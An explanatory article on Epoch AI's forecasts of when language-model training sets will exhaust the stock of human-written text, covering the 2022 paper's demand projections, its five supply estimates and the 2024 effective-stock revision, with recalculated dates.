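# The forecast that low-quality language data will run out between 2030 and 2050

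## What the 2022 paper forecast, and how it projected demand for text

In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and four colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in machine learning, forecast when language models would run short of human writing to learn from. Their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, projected that the largest training sets would grow as large as the whole stock of text, which they called "low-quality language data", between 2030 and 2050. They expected training sets to match the much smaller stock of "high-quality" text before 2026.

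The forecast treats text as exhausted when a single training set, counting each piece of text once, holds as much text as exists. Training does not consume text, so a developer can still train a hundred models on the same page, or train one model on it several times. Developers could also still build bigger models after that date, but they could no longer give them proportionally more fresh text. The forecast therefore needs a demand curve for the size of the largest training set and a supply curve for the stock of text, and the date of exhaustion is where the two cross. The demand curve is of interest largely because of a result published only seven months earlier.

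### Tokens, computation and the Chinchilla rule

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

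*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law as developers add parameters, text or computation. It also gave the estimate of training computation that the later forecasts depend on. For every token the model processes, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about 4 more. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP.

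A developer with a fixed amount of computation, C, has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using nearly all of any increase in C to enlarge the model, with data growing only as C to the power 0.27. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in computation requires only about three and a half times as much text, so running out of text would have been a distant concern. Developers broadly followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of 2020 to early 2022 on around 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

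Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of computation between model size and data in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of computation. Second, they fixed computation at nine levels and varied the model size to find the lowest loss at each. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs. The three methods gave exponents for data of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, which means that data and model size should both grow roughly with the square root of computation. They traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training steps shrink over a run. The earlier team had used the same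 schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule on a large model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable runs at that scale.

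The blogger nostalgebraist argued in a 2022 post, "chinchilla's wild implications", that data would soon become the bottleneck. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the forecast, began from that post. The post's argument used the fitted loss formula, which adds together an irreducible loss, a penalty for having too few parameters and a penalty for having too little text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, later found that the published numbers in the formula fitted the data poorly, and re-estimated them. The argument still holds with the new numbers, because Gopher's shortage of text adds about 0.13 to its loss and its limited size only 0.05. Enlarging the model without finding more text would have reduced only the smaller penalty.

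Later work also supports the 20-to-1 ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula is consistent with it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original model sizes could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, and that the ratio stayed near 20 under each. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now often deliberately overtrain small models, giving them far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. The rule therefore underestimates how much text these developers want.

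### "Low-quality" means everything

The paper uses "low-quality language data" to mean the whole stock of text with no quality filter, including the high-quality part. Ordinary internet users wrote most of it, in posts and comments for example, but it also contains books and encyclopaedias. "High-quality language data" is the portion that has passed some test of usefulness, and it consists of books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and selected web pages. The test for web pages can be quite crude. Kaplan and colleagues used a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3.

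High-quality, filtered text is a subset of the unfiltered text, so it has to run out first, and the forecast had it running out much earlier. In 2022, developers of large models mostly used high-quality text. The low-quality date is therefore something of an outer limit. It assumes that developers who have used up the high-quality text will go on to use all the rest, and that they will count a word from a forum as equal to a word from a textbook.

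### Demand if past growth continues

For the historical projection, Villalobos and colleagues extrapolated the past growth of training sets. They started from 2 trillion words in October 2022 and assumed the total would double every 15.8 months, with an interval from 11.2 to 20.9 months. This is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The growth rate came from Epoch AI's database of notable machine-learning systems. *Trends in training dataset sizes* covers 79 language systems, counts only distinct words, and estimates growth at 0.22 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.28. The projection starts from the largest dataset, FLAN, which had 1.87 trillion words, but its growth rate is based on notable systems of every size since 1990. The compilers suspected that growth had sped up after 2014 but had too few systems to be confident.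 If they were right, the projection underestimates how fast datasets grow.

The largest training set would double a little over seven times between October 2022 and the middle of 2032, growing about 160-fold to some 300 trillion words. At the fast end of the growth-rate interval it would reach that size around the middle of 2029, and at the slow end around the middle of 2035, so uncertainty about the growth rate alone creates a six-year range.

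(The historical projection counts words and the Chinchilla rule counts tokens. At this rate of growth, confusing the two would shift a date by about five months, so little depends on it.)

### Demand if computation sets the pace

Villalobos and colleagues supplemented the historical trend with a projection based on compute, because the trend rested on what they describe in their summary as "an abnormally large increase in compute" over the previous decade. If compute grows more slowly, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule will want less additional text. The compute projection therefore estimates the size of the training set from the amount of compute that developers are likely to have.

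The formula follows in two steps from what has gone before. Training costs C = 6ND, and the best model has D = 20N, so N is D/20. Putting that into the cost gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for the data gives

D = √(20C/6)

with D in tokens and C in FLOP. Take C = 2.5 × 10²⁴. Multiplying by 20 and dividing by 6 gives 8.3 × 10²⁴, and the square root of that is about 2.9 × 10¹², or 2.9 trillion tokens, for a model of about 144 billion parameters. Google's PaLM used almost exactly this much computation. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), it had 540 billion parameters and learned from 780 billion tokens, so the rule would have had Google build a model about a quarter of the size and find nearly four times as much text.

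Demand for text grows with the square root of computation, so a hundredfold increase in computation raises demand tenfold. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is under the same square root, so a developer who overtrains at 80 tokens per parameter needs only twice as much text for the same computation.

For the growth of C, the paper cites Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which starts with training computation doubling every six months and assumes that growth will slow, after roughly 8 to 18 years, to an older pace of doubling about every 20 months. That projection puts most of the probability near the early end of the range. Under the Chinchilla rule, demand for text would double every year during the fast phase and about every three years and four months during the slow one. Demand projected this way can exceed the historical projection at first and fall below it later, and the published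 dates fit this pattern.

The paper's eight-year delay in the exhaustion of low-quality data, relative to the historical projection, is harder to explain. The median forecasts of computation in *Projecting compute trends* are 10^25.9 FLOP in 2025, 10^28.67 in 2030 and 10^32.42 in 2040. Under the formula, these correspond to about 16 trillion tokens in 2025, 400 trillion in 2030 and 30,000 trillion in 2040. All three figures are above the historical projection for the same year, so the low-quality stock should run out earlier than on that projection. The published date must therefore rest on slower growth in computation than the cited medians. Epoch AI had described those medians as "projections, not predictions", a naive continuation of past trends and not its best guess.

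### The dates

These are the median dates at which each demand curve crosses each stock, with 90% intervals in parentheses. Decimals are fractions of a year, so 2032.4 is in late May 2032.

| Stock of text | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| High-quality | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |

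The choice of projection hardly affects the forecast for high-quality text, because demand was expected to reach supply so soon after 2022 that the two curves had little time to diverge. The forecasts for low-quality text differ much more, with medians eight years apart and intervals that overlap only from 2034.6 to 2039.2.

The range "2030 to 2050" is a rounded combination of the two intervals for low-quality data. The historical interval begins in 2028, two years before the range does, and the compute interval ends just before 2050. The combined range is not itself a 90% interval, and the paper gives no single probability for it.

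Villalobos and colleagues give the range as 2030 to 2050 in the abstract, but as 2030 to 2040 in the discussion and conclusion. The shorter range fits the historical interval fairly well and nearly covers the two medians, but it doesn't fit the compute projection, which puts about half of its probability after 2040. Only the wider range matches the table, and Epoch AI's summary also uses it.

### How far the authors trusted it

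The 2022 paper's summary says that all its conclusions rely on the "unrealistic assumptions" that current trends in data use and production will continue and that no major innovation will let models learn more from less data. It suggests that a more realistic model would account for better data efficiency, synthetic data (training text written by a model) and economic factors. There was particular reason to expect progress on efficiency, because raw text had never been scarce. Researchers had therefore had little reason to use less of it, and had probably not yet found the easy ways to do so.

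Some of Epoch AI's staff also estimated the probability that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040, and their combined answer was about 20%. On the paper's projections, the chance that the low-quality stock is exhausted by then is much higher. It is about even if available computation determines how fast datasets grow, and above 95% if the historical trend continues. So the staff mostly expected developers to find a way to keep increasing training computation after demand for text exceeded the stock. The 20% is a rough figure because it is the geometric mean of an unstated number of answers, and a geometric mean is pulled towards low values. Answers of 5%, 20% and 80%, for example, have a geometric mean of 20% but an ordinary average of 35%.

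## How the 2022 paper estimated the stock of low-quality text

Nobody counts all the text in the world, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of low-quality text with five models and combined the results. The highest estimate is about 1,500 times the lowest.

| Model | How it works | Median stock (trillion words) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Words people say or write, times the share that passes through a digital device | 146,000 |
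| Internet users | Population, times internet access, times words per user | 2,010 |
| Popular platforms | Words on YouTube, Twitter and blogs, divided by their share of the internet | 441 |
| Indexed websites | Pages that search engines list, times words per page | 221 |
| Common Crawl | New text in the monthly crawls of a public web archive | 96 |

### Speech, platforms, pages and crawls

In the recorded-speech model, each person says or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, equivalent to between half an hour and two hours of talk at a normal speaking rate. Some share of those words passes through a digital device, in a phone call, a text message or a video meeting, which gives 160,000 to 2.6 million words per person per year. (The paper gives the digital share as 0.5% to 50%, but its yearly figures only follow if the lower end is about 5%, so the 0.5% is probably a misprint.) At the middle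 of that range, a stock of 146,000 trillion words would take some 230 billion person-years to produce, roughly the total lived by everyone since the mid-1980s. The term "recorded" is generous, because phone networks carry calls without keeping them, and most of what people have said on the phone no longer exists in any form.

For popular platforms, the 2022 paper adds up three sources. YouTube's users upload about 500 hours of video a minute, and if 5% to 50% of it contains speech, that makes 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words a year. The paper puts Twitter at 2 to 20 trillion words a year and blogs at 0.2 to 2 trillion. It assumes that these sources make up 5% to 40% of the whole internet, which gives a total of 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year, and scales that total to other years by the number of internet users. The total depends heavily on the assumed share, since dividing by it multiplies the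 sum by 2.5 to 20, and the paper cites no source for that share.

The indexed web consists of the pages that search engines list. "Will we run out of data?" takes the number of these pages to be in the tens of billions and roughly constant over time, with 500 to 50,000 words on each.

Common Crawl's monthly releases held 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed plain text. About half of the web addresses in each crawl were new, so the paper counted half of the text as new and, after allowing for compression, estimated 8 to 44 trillion new words a year. The median stock of 96 trillion words equals about five years of crawling at the middle of that range. This is the only one of the paper's five estimates that starts from text already collected in a form developers could download.

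### The internet-users model in full

The internet-users model gives the forecast its picture of how the stock grows, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. The stock of text in year y is

S(y) = w × ∫ H(x) A(x) dx, summed from 1950 to y

where H is the world's population, A is the share of people with internet access, and w is the number of words an average user writes in a year. For H the authors used historical figures and United Nations projections. For A they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs and levels off as access approaches everyone. In a later version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues print the curve:

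A(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15(x − 2016)))

The 2022 paper estimates that 8% of the world's population had internet access in 2000, 50% in 2016 and 71% in 2022. With about 8 billion people in the world, that makes 5.7 billion users in 2022. Adding up the number of users in each year since 1950 gives about 61 billion user-years, nearly half of them after 2016.

The 2022 paper sets w, the number of words a user writes per year, between 10,000 and 100,000, and justifies the range with two examples. Someone who sends five ten-word text messages a day writes over 18,000 words a year, and a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in six months. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 31,600 words. Multiplying this by 61 billion user-years gives about 1,900 trillion words, close to the published median of 2,010 trillion.

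In the model, users wrote about 180 trillion words in 2022, which is 9% of everything written up to then. Once nearly everyone is online, the yearly addition levels off while the stock keeps growing, so the stock's percentage growth falls. Training sets grow by 69% a year in the historical projection. The forecast has an exhaustion date because of this difference in growth rates, and only an enormous error in the estimated stock would remove that date.

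Villalobos and colleagues checked the shape of the model by fitting three curves to the number of posts submitted to Reddit each month: an exponential for population growth, a sigmoid for spreading access, and the product of the two for both effects together. All three seem to fit on a logarithmic plot. On a linear plot, the product follows recent years much better, because the exponential misses the slowdown in Reddit's growth and the sigmoid flattens out completely.

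This is modest support. The combined curve has more free parameters than either of its parts, so it was bound to fit somewhat better. Reddit's growth also depends on its own popularity, which has little to do with how many people are online. The test doesn't measure the level of the stock either, because it counts posts and not how many words an average user writes.

### One stock from five estimates

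The combined estimate of the stock is 741 trillion words, with an interval from 68.5 trillion to 71,300 trillion, and the stock grows by about 7% a year. The bottom of the interval is a little below the Common Crawl median and the top is about half the recorded-speech median, so the interval mostly reflects differences between the models' estimates.

The authors interpreted this very wide range in terms of who could get the text. A single rich company might assemble about 100 trillion words, and all the technology companies together might have 1,000 trillion. A stock of 10,000 trillion would be available only if somebody recorded private speech and messages. The authors had the least confidence in the two models with the highest estimates, which were based on recorded speech and internet users.

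Figures from the later version of the paper suggest that caution about the internet-users model was justified. In 2020 Meta's messaging apps handled about 100 billion messages a day, and the average message in a sample from WhatsApp had 5.66 words. That is over 200 trillion words a year, more than the model's estimate for everything internet users wrote in 2022. People write much less in more public posts and comments. The average Facebook user writes one post and five comments a month, or fewer than 2,000 words a year, well under the model's minimum of 10,000. So most of the model's 2,010 trillion words are plausibly private messages, which no developer could simply scrape from the web.

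### When the curves cross

The date of exhaustion on the historical projection should follow from four numbers. Training sets start at 2 trillion words in October 2022 and grow by a factor of 1.693 a year. The stock starts at 741 trillion and grows by a factor of 1.0715. They are equal after t years, when

2 × 1.693^t = 741 × 1.0715^t

so that

t = ln(741/2) / ln(1.693/1.0715) = 5.91 / 0.457 ≈ 12.9 years

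which falls in September 2035.

The exhaustion date depends only weakly on the size of the stock. The ratio of training set size to stock grows by 58% a year, so it increases tenfold in about five years. A stock ten times larger would therefore delay exhaustion only to about 2040, and one ten times smaller would bring it forward to 2030. Even across the full interval for the stock, which spans a factor of a thousand, the date only ranges from mid-2030 to late 2045. The stock's growth rate matters even less. Doubling it from 7% to 14% a year would delay exhaustion by about two years.

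But September 2035 is more than three years after the published median of 2032.4. These growth rates would give the published date only if the stock in 2022 were about 160 trillion words, less than a quarter of the combined estimate. The published interval is also too narrow, spanning less than eleven years when the uncertainty in the stock alone should spread the dates over fifteen. The published dates probably come from a smaller and less uncertain estimate of the stock than the printed one, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

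There are at least two ways to get close to the published median. The first is to leave out the two models that Villalobos and colleagues trusted least and average the other three on a logarithmic scale, which gives 210 trillion words and a crossing around the start of 2033. The second is to count only English text. In their summary of the forecast, they say that they estimated the stock of "English language" data, although the models cover internet users and web pages worldwide. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet put the English share of the web's content at about 20% in 2023. Taking 20% of the combined stock gives a crossing in early 2032, and taking 45% gives one around the start of 2034. Neither adjustment appears in the paper, so both are guesses, but they show that the published date is reasonable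 for a stock of public text, or of English text, even if it doesn't follow from the stock printed beside it.

### How far the inputs hold up

Most of the inputs are round numbers, and some contain errors. "Will we run out of data?" assumes 500 million tweets a day of 10 to 50 words each, which comes to 1.8 to 9.1 trillion words a year, but it gives the total as 2 to 20 trillion. The error may be only in the text, because the published upper bound for the whole internet, 110 trillion words a year, is closer to what the corrected Twitter figure gives. Treating each range as a 90% interval and recombining them gives an upper bound near 130 trillion with the corrected figure and above 200 trillion with the printed one.

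The estimate of tweet length is a bigger problem. The later version of the paper puts the average at about 7 tokens, or fewer than 6 words. Because Twitter supplies most of the text in the platforms model, this change alone would cut the model's stock by more than half and make its crossing date about two years earlier.

The indexed-websites model has a similar weakness. Its range of 500 to 50,000 words per page has a geometric midpoint of 5,000, but the same appendix gives 100 to 1,000 words for a blog post and about the same for Common Crawl documents. Epoch AI later measured the average page at about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,300 words. It also found several times more pages than the 2022 figure of "tens of billions", so the errors in page length and page count largely cancelled.

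The demand projection excludes duplicates, but among the supply models only the Common Crawl one adjusts for them, by discounting pages that the crawler has visited before. A news story copied to fifty sites still counts fifty times. The true stock of distinct text must therefore be smaller than estimated, and demand would catch up with it sooner, by a year and a half if half of all text is duplicated.

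The model also assumes that each user produces a constant amount of text, from the early internet to decades into the future. People's habits differ between countries and change with the services they use, and the authors acknowledged leaving this out to keep the model manageable. As evidence for the assumption, they later noted that the number of tweets per user stayed roughly constant between 2012 and 2020. This gives some support for one platform, but it doesn't show whether people moved their writing to other platforms, or from public posts to private chats. A move to private chats would leave the model's total unchanged but shrink the part that a developer can use.

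### Text written by machines

Soon after the forecast came out, readers pointed out that machines were writing a growing part of the web, a problem that none of the five models addresses. A commenter on *Trends in training dataset sizes* argued that the supply of good human text had probably already peaked, and that machines would generate an increasing share of any further growth in the total. Another reader recalled that as Google Translate improved, site owners began using it to produce foreign-language versions of their pages. Researchers looking for human translations to train on then collected these pages too, and had to work hard to screen them out.

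One reader replied that developers could train a classifier to remove machine-written text, and that any text the classifier could not tell from human writing must be good enough to train on. Others objected that poor text can still pass for human, and that a developer about to train a new model has only detectors built with older models. The first reader later withdrew the argument as too glib. A more cautious proposal was to use only trusted sources or text from before a certain date. Freezing the stock at its 2022 size in this way would move the crossing in the simple calculation from September 2035 to the beginning of 2034.

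Later evidence shows that the translation problem was real, and roughly how large it was. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched translations among 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages. The sentences came from Common Crawl snapshots taken before the 2022 forecast. Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1% appeared in three or more languages. Translations were worse for sentences that appeared in more languages. Those in eight or more averaged 68.3 on an automatic quality score, compared with 74.5 for those in only two. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the text that appears in many languages. Most of the English sentences they sampled from this text came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. Somebody had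 probably translated these articles in bulk to earn advertising revenue.

The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation, and the English ones were often the originals. Machine translation makes up a large part of the web only in languages with little text, so it cannot have inflated the 2022 stock by much. It also affects only the models that measure web pages directly, because the internet-users model counts what people write. Language models have since made machine text far cheaper to produce in every language, including English, and a count of web pages would include all of it as new supply. Even so, removing half of the stock would bring the date of exhaustion forward by only a year and a half.

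## The 2024 revision: one filtered stock in place of two

In June 2024, Epoch AI published a new version of the forecast that no longer gave separate dates for low-quality and high-quality text. In *Position: Will we run out of data?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a single "effective stock" of public human text. It includes only text good enough for training, but counts that text several times over because models can usefully be trained on it more than once. They expected the largest training sets to reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032. They neither confirmed nor withdrew the forecast of 2030 to 2050 for low-quality text, but their figures are detailed enough to recalculate it.

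### Counting the indexed web

The new estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues inferred from search results. If a word appears on 1% of web pages and Google reports a billion results for it, the index should hold about 100 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, from common to rare, using word frequencies from a large collection of cleaned web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl has only 75 billion distinct addresses.

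An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 1,750 tokens per page, or about 440 trillion tokens across 250 billion pages. The published estimate of the raw stock is higher, at 510 trillion tokens with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, because it is the median of a simulation that varies the uncertain inputs.

The page count depends on which Google search tool is used. Google's programming interface, which the authors used, reported about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words. Still, a developer can collect this many pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a recent language model, describes 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers, although some may be repeat crawls of the same page.

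Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without clear growth, even though the number of internet users keeps rising. Villalobos and colleagues suggested three explanations. Between 2% and 16% of links break each year, so losses may offset new pages. Google may also keep its index to a fixed size by dropping the least valuable pages, or the growth may be in parts of the world that Google covers poorly. They allowed for the stock to grow by 0% to 10% a year.

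The 2024 estimate for the whole web, including private platforms, is about 3,100 trillion tokens. The 2022 estimate of the combined low-quality stock, 741 trillion words or about 930 trillion tokens, falls between that figure and the 2024 estimate for the indexed web.

### From raw text to effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of the raw text would survive filtering, and that repeating the remainder in training would be worth having three to five times as much text. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 20% and 3.9, and 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 is about 400 trillion tokens, the figure in the paper. Epoch AI's summary on its website gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

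The two adjustments nearly cancel out. Filtering removes about four-fifths of the text and repetition multiplies the rest by about four, so the effective stock is only a little smaller than the whole indexed web used once.

Both adjustments came from research published after the 2022 forecast. Epoch AI had assumed that about half of the high-quality stock had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which limited that stock to about 10 trillion tokens. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested whether a good model needs curated sources. They built a training set, RefinedWeb, from Common Crawl alone and excluded Wikipedia and other sites that curated collections use. They blocked adult and fraudulent sites, extracted the main text of each page, kept only English, discarded repetitive or spam-like pages and removed duplicates.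 This eliminated nearly 90% of the documents and left 5 trillion tokens.

They then trained models of the same design on different collections, including The Pile, a popular curated set that combines web pages with books, papers and online conversations. These are the average scores on six tasks:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
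|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| English web text, unfiltered | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The same, filtered | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered, duplicates removed) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Web text beat the curated set by two or three points, but only after cleaning. The result therefore supported counting cleaned web text as good text, but did not suggest that raw text was just as useful. In a larger test, models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models of similar size.

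Much of the text that Penedo and colleagues discarded was not in English. Filtering and removing duplicates left about a quarter of the English text, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range of 10% to 40%. Filtering has since become more sophisticated. By 2025, the makers of open training sets were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model, as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes. The developers of Beam kept 13.73 trillion distinct tokens from 245 billion pages, which is about 3% of the raw text if the pages were of average length. A developer may discard usable text that it has no room for, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how much text is good enough. But if developers would use no more than 3%, the effective stock would be about 60 trillion tokens.

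### What a second reading is worth

The allowance for repetition came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters once on 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They summarised their results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

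D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the distinct text. Returns fall sharply after about 16 passes, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the distinct text. Epoch AI's factor of three to five corresponds to between three and six passes, where repeated text loses little of its value.

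*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition. The formula allows returns to shrink to nothing but not to turn negative, and the paper found that too many passes make a model worse, with larger models getting worse after fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under their law was a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while under Muennighoff and colleagues' law it was 950 million parameters and seven passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model predicted text better.

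Epoch AI's factor is still fairly well supported. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text directly, by finding how much fresh text would give the same loss. A token in a second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five passes at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Five passes would then be worth three times the distinct text, and ten passes five and a half times, which roughly spans Epoch AI's range. But the models in these measurements had at most 361 million parameters, so the results may not apply to the far larger models that would exhaust the web.

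### Faster demand and a median date of 2028

Villalobos and colleagues also raised their 2022 estimate of how fast the largest training sets grow, from a factor of 1.7 a year to 2.4. To project demand, they gave equal weight to this trend and to a compute projection based on the Chinchilla rule. The median date at which a training set matches the effective stock is 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

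When the paper came out, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* (O'Brien, 2024) reported the paper's growth rates as about 2.5 times a year for text and four times a year for computation. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the computation requires only twice the text. Developers were evidently using more text than that, at least in part because they had begun to overtrain their models.

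Villalobos and colleagues modelled how much overtraining is most profitable for a developer that splits one computing budget between training a model and running it. They assumed that customers want more output when the model is better or the price is lower. Depending on how strongly customers respond, the most profitable ratio of training text to parameters ranges from roughly the Chinchilla ratio to about 100 times that ratio.

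Because of the square root in the compute projection, overtraining by a factor of five uses only 2.2 times as much text for the same computation, and moves the median date from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 uses ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025. Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model at about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio, so a factor of five was not extreme. The 2024 revision still based its main forecast on compute-optimal training because it focused on the most capable models, which developers tend to overtrain less.

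Overtraining has increased since then. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the amount of training text per active parameter in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and that recent models were at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Overtraining brings exhaustion forward only when developers raise the ratio by adding text, and they can also raise it by using fewer parameters. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, the table behind the reported growth, lists Llama 3-70B with 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. The Chinese model Kimi K2, released 15 months later, is listed with 15.5 trillion, or 484 per active parameter, mostly because it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token.

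Once text runs short, developers could also train ever larger models on the same amount of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would be equivalent to scaling up compute-optimal training by up to 100 times, and would sustain progress at a slowing pace for three to six years. They treated 300 trillion tokens as fresh text, although about three-quarters of the effective stock consists of repeats. Larger models tolerate repetition less well, so the true gain is probably smaller.

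### The date for unfiltered text, recalculated

The 2024 figures also give a date for text of every quality, although Epoch AI did not publish one. Suppose that the largest training set held 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the raw indexed web grows by 5% a year from 510 trillion. They are equal after t years, when

10 × 2.4^t = 510 × 1.05^t

so that

t = ln(51) / ln(2.4/1.05) = 3.93 / 0.827 ≈ 4.8 years

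which falls in 2029. For the whole web, with 3,100 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 6.9 years, or 2031.

| Text counted | 2022 forecast (medians) | 2024 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 2024 | 2028 (published) |
| Unfiltered | 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection | 2029 for the indexed web, 2031 for the whole web (calculated) |

The date for filtered text moved about four years later, while the date for all text moved earlier. Faster growth in demand explains most of the change for all text. In the simple calculation with the 2022 figures, training sets reach a stock of 741 trillion words in September 2035. With the same stock and the 2024 demand curve, they reach it around 2030.

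As with the 2022 figures, the date depends only weakly on the size of the stock. It ranges from 2027 to the end of 2030 across the whole interval for the indexed web. It depends much more on how fast demand grows. If training sets grew by the old factor of 1.7 a year from their 2024 level, they would match the indexed web around the end of 2032 and the whole web in 2036, both within the original range of 2030 to 2050.

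Developers also may not want to train on the raw web, even if the estimated stock matches it in size. They could train on the good text again instead of moving on to low-quality text as the 2022 forecast assumed. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the better choice depends on how much computation a developer has. They trained models of various sizes on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as needed. Their smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models could even learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

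Using samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a collection of 240 trillion and estimated that raw text would overtake filtered text as training data at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 20 times the computation at which Epoch AI expected the effective stock to run out. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest training runs in 2030. If computation continued to grow fourfold a year after that, developers would have a reason to train on the raw web from about the end of 2031. This is a very long extrapolation, since the full collection is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, but it puts the first worthwhile use of low-quality text back inside the 2022 forecast's range of 2030 to 2050.

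### Private text

The 2031 date for the whole web also depends on developers training on private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms by dividing the text on each of several large sites by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook, with 100 trillion tokens and a 3.6% share, gives a total of about 3,000 trillion. Reddit, a public site they included as a check, gives only 140 trillion. The average over four sites, on a logarithmic scale, is 760 trillion.

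They estimated that messaging apps produce 165 trillion tokens a year and hold over 1,000 trillion in total. These figures are probably too low, because they converted words into a smaller number of tokens, when there should be more tokens than words. They calculated that adding closed platforms and messages to a generous estimate of the indexed web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half.

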